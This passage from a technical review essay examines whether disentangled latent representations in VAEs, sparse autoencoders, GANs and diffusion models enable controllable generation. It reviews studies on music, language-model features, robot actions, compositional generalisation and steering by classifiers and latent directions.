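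Small differences in this table are harder to interpret than large ones. SS-VQ-VAE's timbre code already identified the instrument with an accuracy of 0.982, so adding the structure code could raise accuracy by at most 0.018, however much timbre information the structure code contained. More generally, the test detects information that is in the other code but missing from the intended one. It can miss information that both codes contain, because adding a duplicate doesn't change the result.

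The audit also found that stretching a recording in time hardly changed its timbre code. The codes kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 to the originals, where 1 means the same direction, and the figure for AFTER was 0.996. Yet the timbre code considerably improved the classifier's estimate of tempo. A code can therefore easily seem to contain less tempo information than it does, because a very small change in it can carry a lot of information.

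The audit examined codes but generated no music from altered ones, so it doesn't establish what a listener would hear. Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues name tests of the output as future work. Borrowing the timbre of a slow recording could slow the music down if the decoder uses the tempo information, but the leakage does no harm if the decoder doesn't use it. The audit is evidence that systems described as disentangled often aren't, but it doesn't test whether disentanglement is necessary or sufficient for control.

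### Features inside language models

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared disentanglement scores with interventions in language models. It studied sparse autoencoders, which, unlike variational autoencoders, have no prior to sample from. At each layer, a language model represents its input as a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder learns to translate that list into a longer one, in which most entries are zero, and back. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, will stand for one concept. A sparse autoencoder generates no text on its own, so to steer the language model, a user changes a feature, translates the result back into activations, and lets the model continue from those.

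Mueller and colleagues used a grammar to generate sentences with known values of four concepts:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (science, news, fantasy or other)

The researchers could set how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

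Most of the correlational scores were high. DCI disentanglement was high, meaning that most features responded to a single concept, and simple classifiers could read every concept almost perfectly from the features. Completeness was low because each concept was spread over many features, and a classifier typically needed about ten of them to perform best. MCC, which scores each concept by its single best feature, was therefore far from perfect. Mueller and colleagues predicted from these results that altering a feature might fail to change the concept it responded to but would seldom affect others.

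They then took the feature that correlated best with each concept value, set it to five times its highest activation in training, and used classifiers at the model's last layer to measure the effects on all the concepts. The features changed their own concepts but also changed others. Selectivity here is the size of the change in the target divided by the sum of the changes in all values of the other three concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across three kinds of autoencoder, two language models and two levels of correlation. The highest selectivity for any single feature was 1.29.

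Each number is the ratio of the intended effect to the sum of the side effects, so at 0.25 the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. A feature for one of the domains can disturb seven values of other concepts. On average, each of those values would change by more than half as much as the target at 0.25, and by about a sixth as much at 0.84.

When Mueller and colleagues changed two features at once, however, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. The sums explained 98% to 100% of the variance in the measured results, even when the two concepts were strongly correlated in training. So the side effects occur because each feature affects several concepts, not because the features interfere with each other.

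Additive side effects are much less of a problem for users than unpredictable ones, because a user who knows that a science feature also makes the text more positive could offset this with a second feature that makes it more negative. Selective control may therefore still be possible with several features even if single features are poorly selective, although Mueller and colleagues didn't test such combinations.

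Some of the poor selectivity may come from the method. Setting a feature to five times its highest activation in training is extreme, like moving a VAE's axis far outside the prior. Using one feature for a concept that is spread over ten features is also a severe test. However, choosing features by their effect on the output instead of their correlation with the input gave slightly lower selectivity. Classifiers inside the model measured the effects, so the results are a good guide to what the model would write, but they are not based on sentences it actually wrote.

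### A model of robot actions

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a case where disentanglement scores agree with the results of interventions. Their model, *GDLAM*, learns from videos of robots and people without a record of their actions. An encoder represents the change between two successive frames as a short code, and a second network predicts the later frame from the earlier one and the code. The code has four groups of 32 numbers. Each group has its own random noise and prior penalty, as in a VAE, and its own mask that determines which parts of the image it can affect. Further training terms push the groups apart and keep the masks small.

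Yang and colleagues scored the codes against the robot's recorded movements, which they hadn't used in training. They then added noise to one group at a time and measured how much the prediction changed inside each group's mask. Leakage is the average change inside the other groups' masks, relative to the prediction there before they added noise.

| Model | MIG | DCI disentanglement | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
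| GDLAM | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| MVP-LAM | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| DreamDojo | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| LAPA | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| UniVLA | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Moto | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

Both scores rank the six models in the same order as leakage does. The rankings also match among six versions of GDLAM that each lack one component. The lower the DCI score, the higher the leakage.

The comparison with the five earlier models is not quite fair. They have no groups, so Yang and colleagues cut each code in half and assigned each half a fixed half of the image. Nothing in those models' training would make the halves independent, while GDLAM's training encourages small, separate masks. The weakened versions of GDLAM are a better comparison because they share its design, but the paper gives two different results for some of them. Without the term that separates static appearance from movement,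 DCI is 0.64 in the main text and 0.83 in an appendix.

Leakage also measures where the image changes, not which concepts change. If changing one group both moved the robot's gripper and opened it, both changes would fall inside the group's own mask and count as success. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may not correspond to anything a person would name. Because the interventions were random noise or groups copied from other clips, the experiments couldn't test whether a user gets a requested movement.

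Yang and colleagues came closer to answering that question. They used the codes to train a model that generates video of a robot at work, and scored how well the video followed the specified actions. The score was 0.121 with GDLAM's codes and 0.085 with DreamDojo's. But GDLAM's codes also contained more information about the actions, so better separation may not explain the improvement.

### How well the results agree, and what they suggest for images

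Disentanglement scores predicted the effects of interventions in the robot study but not in the other two intervention studies. The range of scores partly explains this difference. GDLAM and the models compared with it had DCI scores from 0.49 to 0.88, whereas Pati and Lerch's label-based models all scored about equally well. In the melody study, too, the model with clearly lower scores gave clearly worse control. Large differences in scores may therefore help predict control, even though small ones do not.

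The interventions also measured different things. GDLAM's masks limit where each group can act on the prediction, so its separation is partly built into the network that produces the output. In the melody models and the sparse autoencoders, the training terms that separate concepts act on the codes, and a later network can recombine those concepts. Mueller and colleagues' case is the more extreme, because the features were trained after the language model was finished. A VAE's decoder is trained together with its encoder, so the low selectivity in language models is probably a poor guide to the size of side effects in a VAE.

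The melody study is the closest to an image VAE, but its figures probably overstate the problem for images. Because a melody is a sequence of discrete notes, a slightly wrong code can produce a wrong note and an invalid scale, while in an image it more often blurs or enlarges a shape slightly. Most factors in dSprites vary along a range, while most melody factors are categories with no natural order. Music models also tend to need a much weaker prior penalty, which makes gaps in the latent space more likely. Pati and Lerch (2020) set β to 4 for their β-VAEs on images and to 0.001 on music.

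The ranking of the three losses is even less likely to carry over. AR-VAE came last on melodies, but it was designed for continuous attributes. For an attribute like size, a slider needs latent values that follow the order of the attribute's values. The 2020 AR-VAE paper reported effective control of position in dSprites and of thickness and slant in handwritten digits. *Attri-VAE* (2022) applies the same loss to medical images.

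The central finding should carry over to other kinds of data, because none of the three losses directly constrains the decoder. To test how much this matters for images, one could train the same three models on dSprites and calibrate their size axes by the white area of each decoded shape.

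## Tests on combinations of concepts absent from training

The factors of dSprites have 113 values in total, which combine into 737,280 images. A decoder that learned the effect of each value separately could draw the whole dataset after training on a small part of it. Giving each factor its own latent axis seems to make this possible. If shape has one axis and colour another, and the model can draw red squares and blue circles, then the code for a red circle combines two familiar values. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) predicted that a model that had captured the factors could recombine their values in new ways.

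A training set with only red squares and blue circles would not allow a fair test, because shape and colour would always change together and nothing would show that they are separate concepts. Experimenters therefore include every value in several combinations, withhold other combinations, and test whether the trained model can produce them. In an early success, *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) removed digits such as thick sevens or narrow zeros from the training data, and the model still reconstructed them. But Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* that the experiment did not vary the degree of disentanglement, so an entangled model might have done just as well.

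### Squares missing from half the canvas

Montero and colleagues trained ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs on dSprites and 3D Shapes, with three random seeds per setting. They withheld combinations of concepts from training in three ways and tested whether the models could reconstruct the missing images.

| Test | Missing from the dSprites training set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recombination to element | Ellipses in one corner, within one range of sizes and angles | Models succeeded |
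| Recombination to range | All squares in the right half of the picture | Models failed |
| Extrapolation | All shapes in the right half of the picture | Models failed |

The first test removes about one picture in 243, and each missing picture closely resembles others in the training set. The second removes one in six. The training set still contains squares on the left and hearts and ellipses on the right, so separate axes for shape and position should be enough to produce the missing squares on the right.

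The DCI-based disentanglement scores varied widely between models but had no relation to success. The level of disentanglement did affect how the models failed. When asked for a square on the right, the more entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape that appeared there in the training data. A user might find the second failure harder to notice because the picture looks normal.

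None of the unsupervised models was perfectly disentangled, so Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder without an encoder and gave it the true factor values as its code. It had a lower reconstruction error than the other models on pictures left out of training, but even with these disentangled inputs it did not draw the new combinations. This is the most important result for controllable generation, because someone requesting a new combination sets the code by hand and uses only the decoder.

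Models partly succeeded in a few cases. In 3D Shapes, where the training set left out oblong objects in half of the colours, models did better on cyan oblong objects than on magenta ones. Cyan is close to green, and the training set did include green oblong objects. Montero and colleagues conclude that the models rely on similarity to training pictures instead of combining concepts.

### Whether the encoder or the decoder fails

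A reconstruction can fail because the encoder gives the new picture a wrong code or because the decoder draws the wrong picture from a correct code. The decoder trained on true factor values shows that decoders can fail even with correct codes. *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study, found that encoders also gave new pictures wrong codes.

The researchers trained models to combine two pictures on instruction, for example by taking the shape from one and everything else from the other. This training produced highly disentangled codes. When the encoder received a combination withheld from training, such as a square on the right, its code shifted towards the codes of familiar combinations. The same shift appeared in encoders that the researchers trained only to report the true factor values. In another check, they trained a model on all the data, froze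 its decoder, and retrained the encoder with combinations missing. Reconstruction still failed, and the decoder could not be the cause because it had been trained on all the data.

Encoder errors matter less when the starting picture shows a combination that appeared in training. If a user enlarges a small red heart and training included small red hearts but no large ones, the encoder's code for the starting picture is probably accurate, but the decoder still has to draw a combination it has never produced. If the starting picture is also a new combination, both networks can fail.

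The follow-up also found combinations that models handled well. In 3D Shapes, they correctly reconstructed withheld pairings of floor colour and wall colour. In MPI3D, a dataset of robot arm photographs, they could combine a salmon background with shapes that had never appeared against it in training. Montero and colleagues call these pairs of factors non-interactive because each factor determines different pixels. Shape and position are interactive because both affect whether a given pixel is white. A model with discrete latent variables also failed on the missing squares, so shape being a category does not seem to fully explain the failure.

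Some of the disagreement in the literature may come from whether the tested concepts affect the same pixels. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) cites two studies in which the disentanglement of VAEs was unrelated or even inversely related to success on new combinations. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) cites other work that found benefits in specific settings. Almost any competent model will do well on new combinations of wall and floor colours, which affect separate pixels. A large red heart is harder to generate, because size, colour and shape all affect the same pixels.

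### Values outside the training range

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, tested encoders from 17 approaches, including β-VAE, weakly supervised methods, and networks trained directly on labels. They trained more than 2,000 models on about 30% of each dataset and measured how well the models inferred the factors in the rest.

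When a factor went beyond its training range, predictions of that factor moved towards the training average. For example, if the training shapes had sizes from 1 to 4, with an average of 2.5, a model given a shape of size 6 would typically predict a size closer to 2.5, often one from the training set. Predictions of the other factors, such as position, usually stayed fairly accurate.

Unlike Montero and colleagues, Schott and colleagues found a mostly positive relation between DCI disentanglement and performance on the withheld data, with a correlation of 0.63. But they measured how well another network could predict the factors from the latent codes, rather than the images a decoder produced, and they never withheld combinations that involved shape. The disentangled models also did worse overall than networks trained directly on labels.

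Decoders have similar trouble with unfamiliar values. When the training set had no shapes on the right, the decoders in Montero et al. (2021) produced something close to the nearest training image, with the shape near the middle of the canvas. Turning a size axis past the largest training size may therefore not produce a larger shape, even if the axis is well calibrated within the training range.

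### Why a decoder overlays familiar pictures

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines the decoder's failure with a simple task. The decoder receives a horizontal position x and a vertical position y as separate inputs and has to draw one soft-edged spot at that position. The training images cover every value of x and every value of y, but none has a spot in a square region at the centre.

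When given coordinates in the region left out of training, the decoders produced images with several spots instead of one. Some matched the requested x and others the requested y, with the remaining coordinate taking a value seen in training. The decoders were in effect overlaying training images that matched one of the two requested coordinates. Liang and colleagues traced the problem through the network and found that later layers mixed x and y again, although the inputs kept them separate.

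The architecture can make a difference. In *Lost in Latent Space*, a spatial broadcast decoder, which gives the network the coordinates of every pixel along with the code, handled circles in the centre when the training data had none there. It failed when the dataset had two shapes and only squares were missing from the centre.

### Decoders that add separate contributions

Training on some combinations can determine the rest if the decoder can only combine concepts in a restricted way. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) prove this for additive decoders in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*. An additive decoder draws a separate image for each group of latent values and adds the images pixel by pixel:

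f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂)

Take a canvas with two columns of two pixels each. One ball is in the left column and another in the right, and each can be high or low. We list the pixels as left-top, left-bottom, right-top, right-bottom, and write 1 where there is a ball. Training includes three of the four combinations:

- both low: (0, 1, 0, 1)
- only the left ball high: (1, 0, 0, 1)
- only the right ball high: (0, 1, 1, 0)

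For any additive decoder, the picture with both balls high must equal the second picture plus the third minus the first:

(1, 0, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 1, 0) − (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 1, 0)

The decoder's restrictions force it to produce the correct fourth picture. An unrestricted decoder could fit the three training pictures perfectly and still produce anything for the fourth.

The theorem assumes that the true process is additive and sufficiently nonlinear, that the training codes form a connected region, and that an additive model reconstructs the training data perfectly. Under these and some technical conditions, each group of latent values represents one object, even though the theorem does not assume that the axes are already separate. The decoder is then also correct for every combination of values that appeared individually in training, even if the objects' positions were correlated there.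 The guarantee does not cover extrapolation to values that never appeared.

Lachapelle and colleagues compared additive and ordinary decoders on pictures of two balls that moved up and down. No training picture showed both balls in the upper half. In the typical run they illustrate, only the additive decoder could generate pictures with both balls high. On the withheld pictures, the average rank correlation between the latent axes and the true heights was 0.90 for models with additive decoders and 0.74 for those with ordinary decoders.

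Occlusion breaks the rule. Suppose two objects share a row of three pixels. Object A has brightness 1, and object B, which is in front, has brightness 2. Training includes these pictures:

- A in the first pixel and B in the third: (1, 0, 2)
- A in the second and B in the third: (0, 1, 2)
- A in the first and B in the second: (1, 2, 0)

If both objects are in the second pixel, B hides A and the picture should be (0, 2, 0). The additive rule instead gives (0, 1, 2) + (1, 2, 0) − (1, 0, 2) = (0, 3, 0), as if the objects were transparent and their light added up. Lachapelle and colleagues also note that some new combinations make no sense, such as two solid balls in the same location.

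The same arithmetic goes wrong for a single object's size and colour. An additive decoder trained on small blue, small red and large blue hearts against black would have to draw

large red = large blue + small red − small blue.

In the middle of the heart, this gives blue + red − blue, which is red. Near the edge, where the small hearts leave the background black, it gives blue, so the result is a red heart with a blue rim. Additive decoders suit scenes made of separate objects, but they don't provide separate controls for the properties of one object.

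### Allowing limited interaction

Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, extend the guarantee to some concepts that interact. They rank interactions by their complexity. At order zero, no pixel responds to two concepts at once, as with floor and wall colour. At order one, two concepts can affect the same pixel, but neither changes the other's effect, which makes the decoder additive. At order two, one concept can change the other's effect, but only in a simple way. For two concepts with one axis each, every pixel then has the form

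a(z₁) + b(z₂) + k z₁z₂,

where a and b can be any smooth functions and k is a constant for that pixel.

For example, let a pixel's brightness be the strength of the light times the reflectance of the surface. Training includes strengths and reflectances of 1, 2 and 3, but no picture in which both are 3. The additive rule predicts 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 for the missing combination, although the correct brightness is 9. For a second-order decoder, the four training pictures in which both values are 1 or 2 determine k, since 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. Each factor rises by 2 from 1 to 3, so the correction is 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, which raises the prediction from 5 to 9.

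Brady and colleagues prove that a model disentangled on the training data remains correct for all new combinations of familiar values if the true process and the learned decoder both have interactions of at most order two. This restriction must hold for the new codes as well as the training codes. They conjecture that similar results hold for higher orders.

Size and colour in the running example fall outside the proven cases. A pixel near the heart's edge stays black until the heart is large enough to cover it, and then takes the heart's colour, so its response to colour jumps at a certain size instead of changing in proportion to size. Rescaling the size axis cannot fix this, because the heart covers different pixels at different sizes.

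The practical evidence is also incomplete. Brady and colleagues built a VAE with a penalty for pixels that depend on several objects at once. It separated objects well, but they did not test it on combinations withheld from training.

### Training a decoder to combine concepts

Liang and colleagues found two ways to help the network draw soft spots at combinations of x and y missing from training. One was to turn each value of x and y into its own image-sized pattern inside the network, and to penalise complicated patterns. The network then learned bands aligned with the picture's axes and drew the missing combinations much better, even when the withheld region was in a corner.

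The other remedy added training pictures of vertical stripes, which show only an x position, and horizontal stripes, which show only a y position. A decoder trained on stripes alone drew a cross at the requested place. Adding a modest number of ordinary spots to the training data taught it to keep only the intersection. With spots alone, the number of training pictures needed grew with roughly the cube of the picture's width, so doubling the width required about eight times as much data, compared with twice as much when stripes were included.

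The theory of additive decoders helps to explain why this works. A soft spot is a vertical stripe multiplied by a horizontal one, so its logarithm is the sum of the stripes' logarithms. Lachapelle and colleagues note that their results still apply when a known invertible function, such as an exponential, follows the sum. The decoder learns the separate parts from the stripes and how to combine them from the spots. The equivalent for a heart is less clear, since no picture can show size without some shape. Liang and colleagues leave tests on standard datasets and more natural images to future work.

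*Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (2026) proves, for a class of models, that training on data in which each factor shifts alone can be enough to generate data in which several shift together. The number of training conditions grows in proportion to the number of factors, while the number of new combinations grows exponentially. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the relation between disentanglement and generalization to new combinations as unclear, and focuses on interacting factors, which it treats as the hard case.

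Tests of control also need to measure the decoder's output. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025) withholds pairings of animals with backgrounds, textures or other animals, but measures how well a classifier can identify the contents from the latent code. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) is better suited to testing control because it checks each factor in the generated images, using classifiers trained on every combination, including those withheld from the generator. It also separates requests that differ from the nearest training combination in one factor from those that differ in two.

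Separate axes let a user specify a large red heart, but the decoder also has to combine size, colour and shape the way they combine in pictures. The decoder's structure can enforce this when the concepts interact in simple ways. Otherwise, the training data must include enough examples of the concepts interacting for the decoder to learn how they combine, and no current theorem covers this case. A user with labelled data can check by withholding a similar combination, such as large blue squares, retraining the model, and counting how many of the requested pictures come out large, blue and square.

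## Control without disentangled training

In those tests, a user asks for a large red heart by setting one coordinate for each concept. A user can also choose codes by what they decode to, so control does not require disentangled representations, although Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues describe them as necessary. They would be necessary if setting coordinates one at a time were the only way to choose a code.

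### Choosing codes by their output

In the model with axes rotated by 45 degrees, every code with z₁ − z₂ = 2.83 gives a shape of size 2. To sample such codes, draw t from a standard normal and set

z₁ = (t + 2)/√2  and  z₂ = (t − 2)/√2.

Every shape in the batch now has a size of exactly 2. Its colour is t, so colours vary just as they do in the data. With the same decoder, fixing z₁ alone left size with half its variance.

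The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If c stands for the user's request, then

p(z | c) ∝ p(z) p(c | z),

where p(c | z) is the probability that code z decodes to something that meets the request. The simplest way to apply the rule is rejection sampling: draw codes from the prior and keep each one with probability p(c | z).

The rule does not depend on the latent axes. The functions in the impossibility theorem mix all the factors of a disentangled code but leave the prior unchanged. If we apply one of them to the code and adjust the decoder and p(c | z) to match, the rule selects the transformed versions of the same codes, and the decoder produces the same images. A completely mixed code therefore gives as much control over sampling as a disentangled one, provided p(c | z) is accurate.

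The rule also works for correlated concepts. In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.8 between size and colour, fixing z₁ at 2 gave shapes that were too blue and too uniform. Choosing codes with 0.95z₁ − 0.32z₂ = 1.90 instead gives shapes whose colours vary exactly as they do among real shapes of that size. With separate axes and an independent prior, the user would have to supply the correlation by hand. To vary colour independently of size, however, the user must also choose the colours and apply the rule to each pair of values.

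Controlling generation this way requires computing p(c | z), usually with a classifier trained on labels. The decoder also has to work on the selected codes. Rejection sampling can be slow. If one code in a thousand meets the request, it needs about a thousand draws for each success.

### Steering an ordinary autoencoder

In *Latent Constraints*, Engel, Hoffman and Roberts (2017) added controls to VAEs they had already trained with the ordinary objective. They had set the assumed pixel noise low, which gave sharp reconstructions of faces but strange random samples. They then trained a small network, the critic, to recognise codes that could have come from real pictures with the requested attributes. They trained another network, the actor, to move random draws from the prior to codes that the critic scored highly. This moves the draws away from parts of the latent space that real pictures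 don't occupy, as well as towards the requested attributes.

Engel and colleagues tested ten attributes of celebrity faces, such as glasses, hats and smiles. A separate classifier agreed with the request for 94.2% of attributes in generated faces, and with the labels for 93.6% in real photographs. Most faces have no hat or glasses, so accuracy alone is a lenient measure. Recall, the share of attributes requested as present that the classifier found, was 0.904 for generated faces and 0.893 for real ones. Engel and colleagues suggest that the generated faces may have exaggerated features, which are easier to classify. When they penalised the actor for moving codes far, recall fell to 0.863, but the faces became more varied. The requests copied the labels of real photographs, so the test covered only combinations of attributes that occur in the data.

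Their second experiment needed no labels. They trained a VAE on 16-bar melodies and used a short program to check whether all the notes in a decoded melody belonged to the C major scale. Only 0.43% of random samples passed, so rejection sampling would have needed about 230 draws per success. With the actor, 70.8% passed. The average number of notes changed little, rising from 42% to 46% of a target of 192. A second actor, trained to meet that target as well, produced melodies that stayed in the scale 62.4% of the time and had enough notes 84.9% of the time.

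Engel and colleagues trained their critic on the program's scores for decoded melodies, so its output could reflect the decoder's faults. The label losses in Pati and Lerch's melody models, by contrast, applied only to the encoder.

Nobody measured disentanglement in these VAEs, and some of their axes may have matched attributes anyway. But the critic takes the whole latent code as input, which is 1,024 numbers for a face, and the method doesn't require finding an axis that represents a concept.

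Das, Sercu and colleagues (2020) used rejection sampling to design peptides (short chains of amino acids) that kill bacteria, in *Accelerating Antimicrobial Discovery with Controllable Deep Generative Models and Molecular Dynamics*. Their model was a Wasserstein autoencoder, a relative of the VAE that matches the aggregate posterior to the prior directly. Because the aggregate posterior could still differ from the prior, they fitted a mixture of 100 normal distributions to the training codes and sampled from that mixture instead of the prior. A linear classifier given only the codes recognised antimicrobial peptides with 87.4% accuracy, compared with 88.0% for a classifier given the sequences. *Sample-Efficient Generation of Novel Photo-acid Generator Molecules using a Deep Generative Model* (2021) applies the same procedure to molecules that release acid when exposed to light.

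The codes were much less informative about toxicity, so Das and colleagues left it out of the sampling and screened the decoded peptides for it. They generated about 90,000 peptides, narrowed them down with further classifiers and physical simulations, and made 20. Two were potent against bacteria, and the other 18 were false positives. Because of the screening, we can't tell how well the sampling worked by itself. But all 20 had passed the classifiers, so a study that judged its output with classifiers, as most work on faces does, would have counted them all as successes.

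### The same rule in adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The generator turns a random code into an image, much like a VAE's decoder, but a GAN has no encoder. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *GANSpace* that, with the usual normal prior, the axes of a GAN's latent space are equivalent to random directions. GANs also lack the independent encoder noise that favours particular axes in a VAE, so they are a good place to look for control without aligned axes.

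Nie, Vahdat and Anandkumar (2021), in *Controllable and Compositional Generation with Latent-Space Energy-Based Models*, applied Bayes' rule to StyleGAN2, a GAN that produces realistic faces. They left the generator unchanged and trained only a classifier on 10,000 labelled codes, which took about two minutes. Their method gradually moves each random code towards the requested attributes instead of rejecting bad draws. When they asked for faces with or without glasses, 99.8% of the results were correct, and the FID was 20.93, close to the unmodified generator's 20.87. When they specified gender, smile and age together, accuracy was 96.9% for gender and 98.2% for smile, and FID rose to 24.52.

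Nie and colleagues also changed head angle, smile, age and glasses one after another in the same face. For each edit, they took the improvement in the target attribute and subtracted the largest change in any other attribute. A perfect score would be 1. Their average was 0.735, compared with 0.569 for StyleFlow, an earlier method. To achieve this, they penalised changes in the attributes not being edited. The penalty covers only attributes with a classifier, so unlabelled features could still change, and they used an additional step to limit changes to one of these, the background.

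The method could also produce combinations absent from its training data. When asked for faces aged 15 with a beard, glasses and no smile, it got the smile right 93.5% of the time and the glasses 98.2%, compared with 67.9% and 69.4% for StyleFlow. These figures don't measure how many of the faces combined the beard with the right age, which is the unusual part of the request.

### Directions found after training

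Many editing methods use a direction in latent space that a user can add to any code. This is simpler than using a classifier of whole codes. *Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) made a "smile vector" for VAEs and GANs by subtracting the average code of unsmiling faces from that of smiling ones. Removing a smile with this vector also made faces look more male.

The smile vector also shifts gender because the two attributes are correlated in White's data, where men make up 35% of the smiling faces and 48% of the unsmiling ones. If each attribute adds its own vector to the code, the smile vector is the pure smile effect minus 0.13 times the difference between the average man and woman. The correlation with open mouths is stronger. 75% of smiling faces have them but only 23% of unsmiling ones, so the smile vector includes about half of an "open mouth" vector. White duplicated pictures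 until the attributes were balanced, which removed the gender shift and gave separate vectors for smiles and open mouths. *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) found the same pattern across 13 attributes. For example, the vector for baldness pointed partly in the same direction as those for grey hair and glasses.

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, generated 500,000 faces, labelled them with a classifier, and found the flat boundary in latent space that best separated faces with an attribute, such as glasses, from faces without it. Moving a code at right angles to the glasses boundary adds or removes glasses. The directions for age, gender and glasses overlapped, as those attributes do in the training photographs, so changing one attribute could also change the others. To reduce these side effects, the researchers subtracted from each direction the part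 it shared with the others.

*Multi-attribute balanced sampling for disentangled GAN controls* (Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues, 2021) compared this correction with balancing the attributes before looking for directions. For a GAN trained on celebrity faces, each cell in the table below gives the change in a classifier's score for the intended attribute, then the largest change for any of the other three.

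| Direction | Uncorrected | Shared part removed | Balanced samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0.39, 0.34 | 0.27, 0.10 | 0.32, 0.07 |
| Gender | 0.50, 0.22 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.42, 0.05 |
| Smile | 0.37, 0.07 | 0.36, 0.04 | 0.36, 0.02 |
| Age | 0.15, 0.31 | 0.13, 0.11 | 0.14, 0.13 |

Both corrections work well for glasses, gender and smiles. But the uncorrected age direction changed the gender score twice as much as the age score, and even with balanced samples the two changes were almost equal. Balancing also requires examples of rare combinations of attributes, and Doubinsky and colleagues generated a million faces to collect enough of them.

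The generator's structure also affects control. StyleGAN first converts the random code into an intermediate code, and in that space Shen and colleagues found the directions for different attributes nearly at right angles without any correction. Nie and colleagues' method also worked best there. The organisation of the latent space can therefore still affect how well these methods work. StyleGAN's training has no term that rewards disentanglement, but it still produces a space in which concepts are easier to separate.

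Directions can be found without labels. Härkönen and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA) to StyleGAN's intermediate codes, then looked at what each component changed and named it. Some components mixed concepts. One changed both head rotation and gender, but applying it only in the generator's first three layers gave a purer rotation. Their evidence is mostly pictures. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, found that PCA edits can be highly entangled and that independent component analysis gives better-separated ones.

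Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*, asked whether such directions score as well as disentangled VAEs. They trained StyleGAN2 on standard benchmarks and used four methods to find ten directions each, without labels. For each method, they trained an encoder to predict an image's position along the ten directions. The scores were similar to those of most VAEs in Locatello and colleagues' large experiment, though Khrulkov's team had to estimate the VAE scores from published plots for most datasets. They conclude that extra training terms for disentanglement "may not be necessary".

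That conclusion is reasonable for disentanglement scores, but the scores were modest. On 3D Shapes, average MIG ranged from 0.16 to 0.40, depending on the method used to find the directions. The scores also describe the new encoder, so they don't measure how cleanly a user could edit images with these directions. *Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models* (2021) gives some evidence about the generator. In a GAN trained on simple scenes, a direction for floor colour or background colour had the same kind of effect from any starting point, but a direction that combined the two did not.

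### Control through text prompts

Murthy, Monsefi and Ramnath (2026), in *Controlla*, describe diffusion models as the dominant approach to controllable image generation. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it over many steps. At each step it needs to know in which direction the image becomes more probable, and Bayes' rule splits that direction into two parts:

∇ log p(x | c) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(c | x)

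Each denoising step in a guided diffusion model combines two adjustments: one makes the image more realistic, and the other makes it fit the user's request. A classifier can supply the second adjustment. A model trained both with and without text prompts doesn't need a classifier, because it can use the difference between its predictions with and without the prompt. Users can increase the weight on that difference to make the image follow the prompt more closely.

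The prompt enters the network through cross-attention, which lets each part of the image use the words relevant to it. According to Murthy and colleagues, users now combine prompts with other tools. ControlNet adds spatial guides such as outlines or poses, DreamBooth adapts a model to a specific person or object, and systems such as FLUX.1 Kontext edit an existing image from written instructions.

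Many of these systems generate compressed codes that a pretrained autoencoder decodes into an image. The user never sets a coordinate of those codes. Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* that diffusion architectures don't naturally produce compact codes with separate factors. The most widely used image generators therefore offer a good deal of control without an axis for each concept, but they depend on captions for their training images. The user's separate inputs come from language rather than the latent space, since "large", "red" and "heart" are already separate words in the prompt.

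### What separate axes still offer

If a VAE already has a reliable size axis, a user can set the size almost instantly and without a classifier. By comparison, Nie and colleagues' method took 0.68 seconds to generate 16 faces with one requested attribute and 4.81 seconds with three.

An axis also takes fewer labels to find than a general direction. In a 512-dimensional space, a general direction has 512 unknown weights, whereas choosing an axis only requires comparing 512 candidates. A few hundred labels may be enough for that, as in the restaurant review example. GAN methods avoid a shortage of labels by using an image classifier to label as many generated pictures as necessary, but people still had to label the photographs used to train the classifier.

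Fine, continuous control without an axis requires a model that predicts the attribute's value instead of a yes-or-no classifier. Nie and colleagues treat age this way, with a tolerance of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the same tolerance in the rotated model, a request for size 2 would give sizes averaging 1.98 with a standard deviation of 0.10, compared with 0.71 from fixing z₁. A smaller tolerance would give more precise sizes but leave fewer acceptable codes. A predictor trained on a few coarse labels would not support this precision, whereas an attribute can vary smoothly along a good axis even if nobody has measured it.

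The best reason to want disentangled axes is probably that they can help users find concepts nobody has labelled. A classifier can find only labelled concepts, but a user can go through a VAE's ten axes and notice that one changes the lighting. GANSpace offers a similar list of directions to explore. With either method, someone still has to look at the results and recognise the concept, and the list may not contain the one the user wants.

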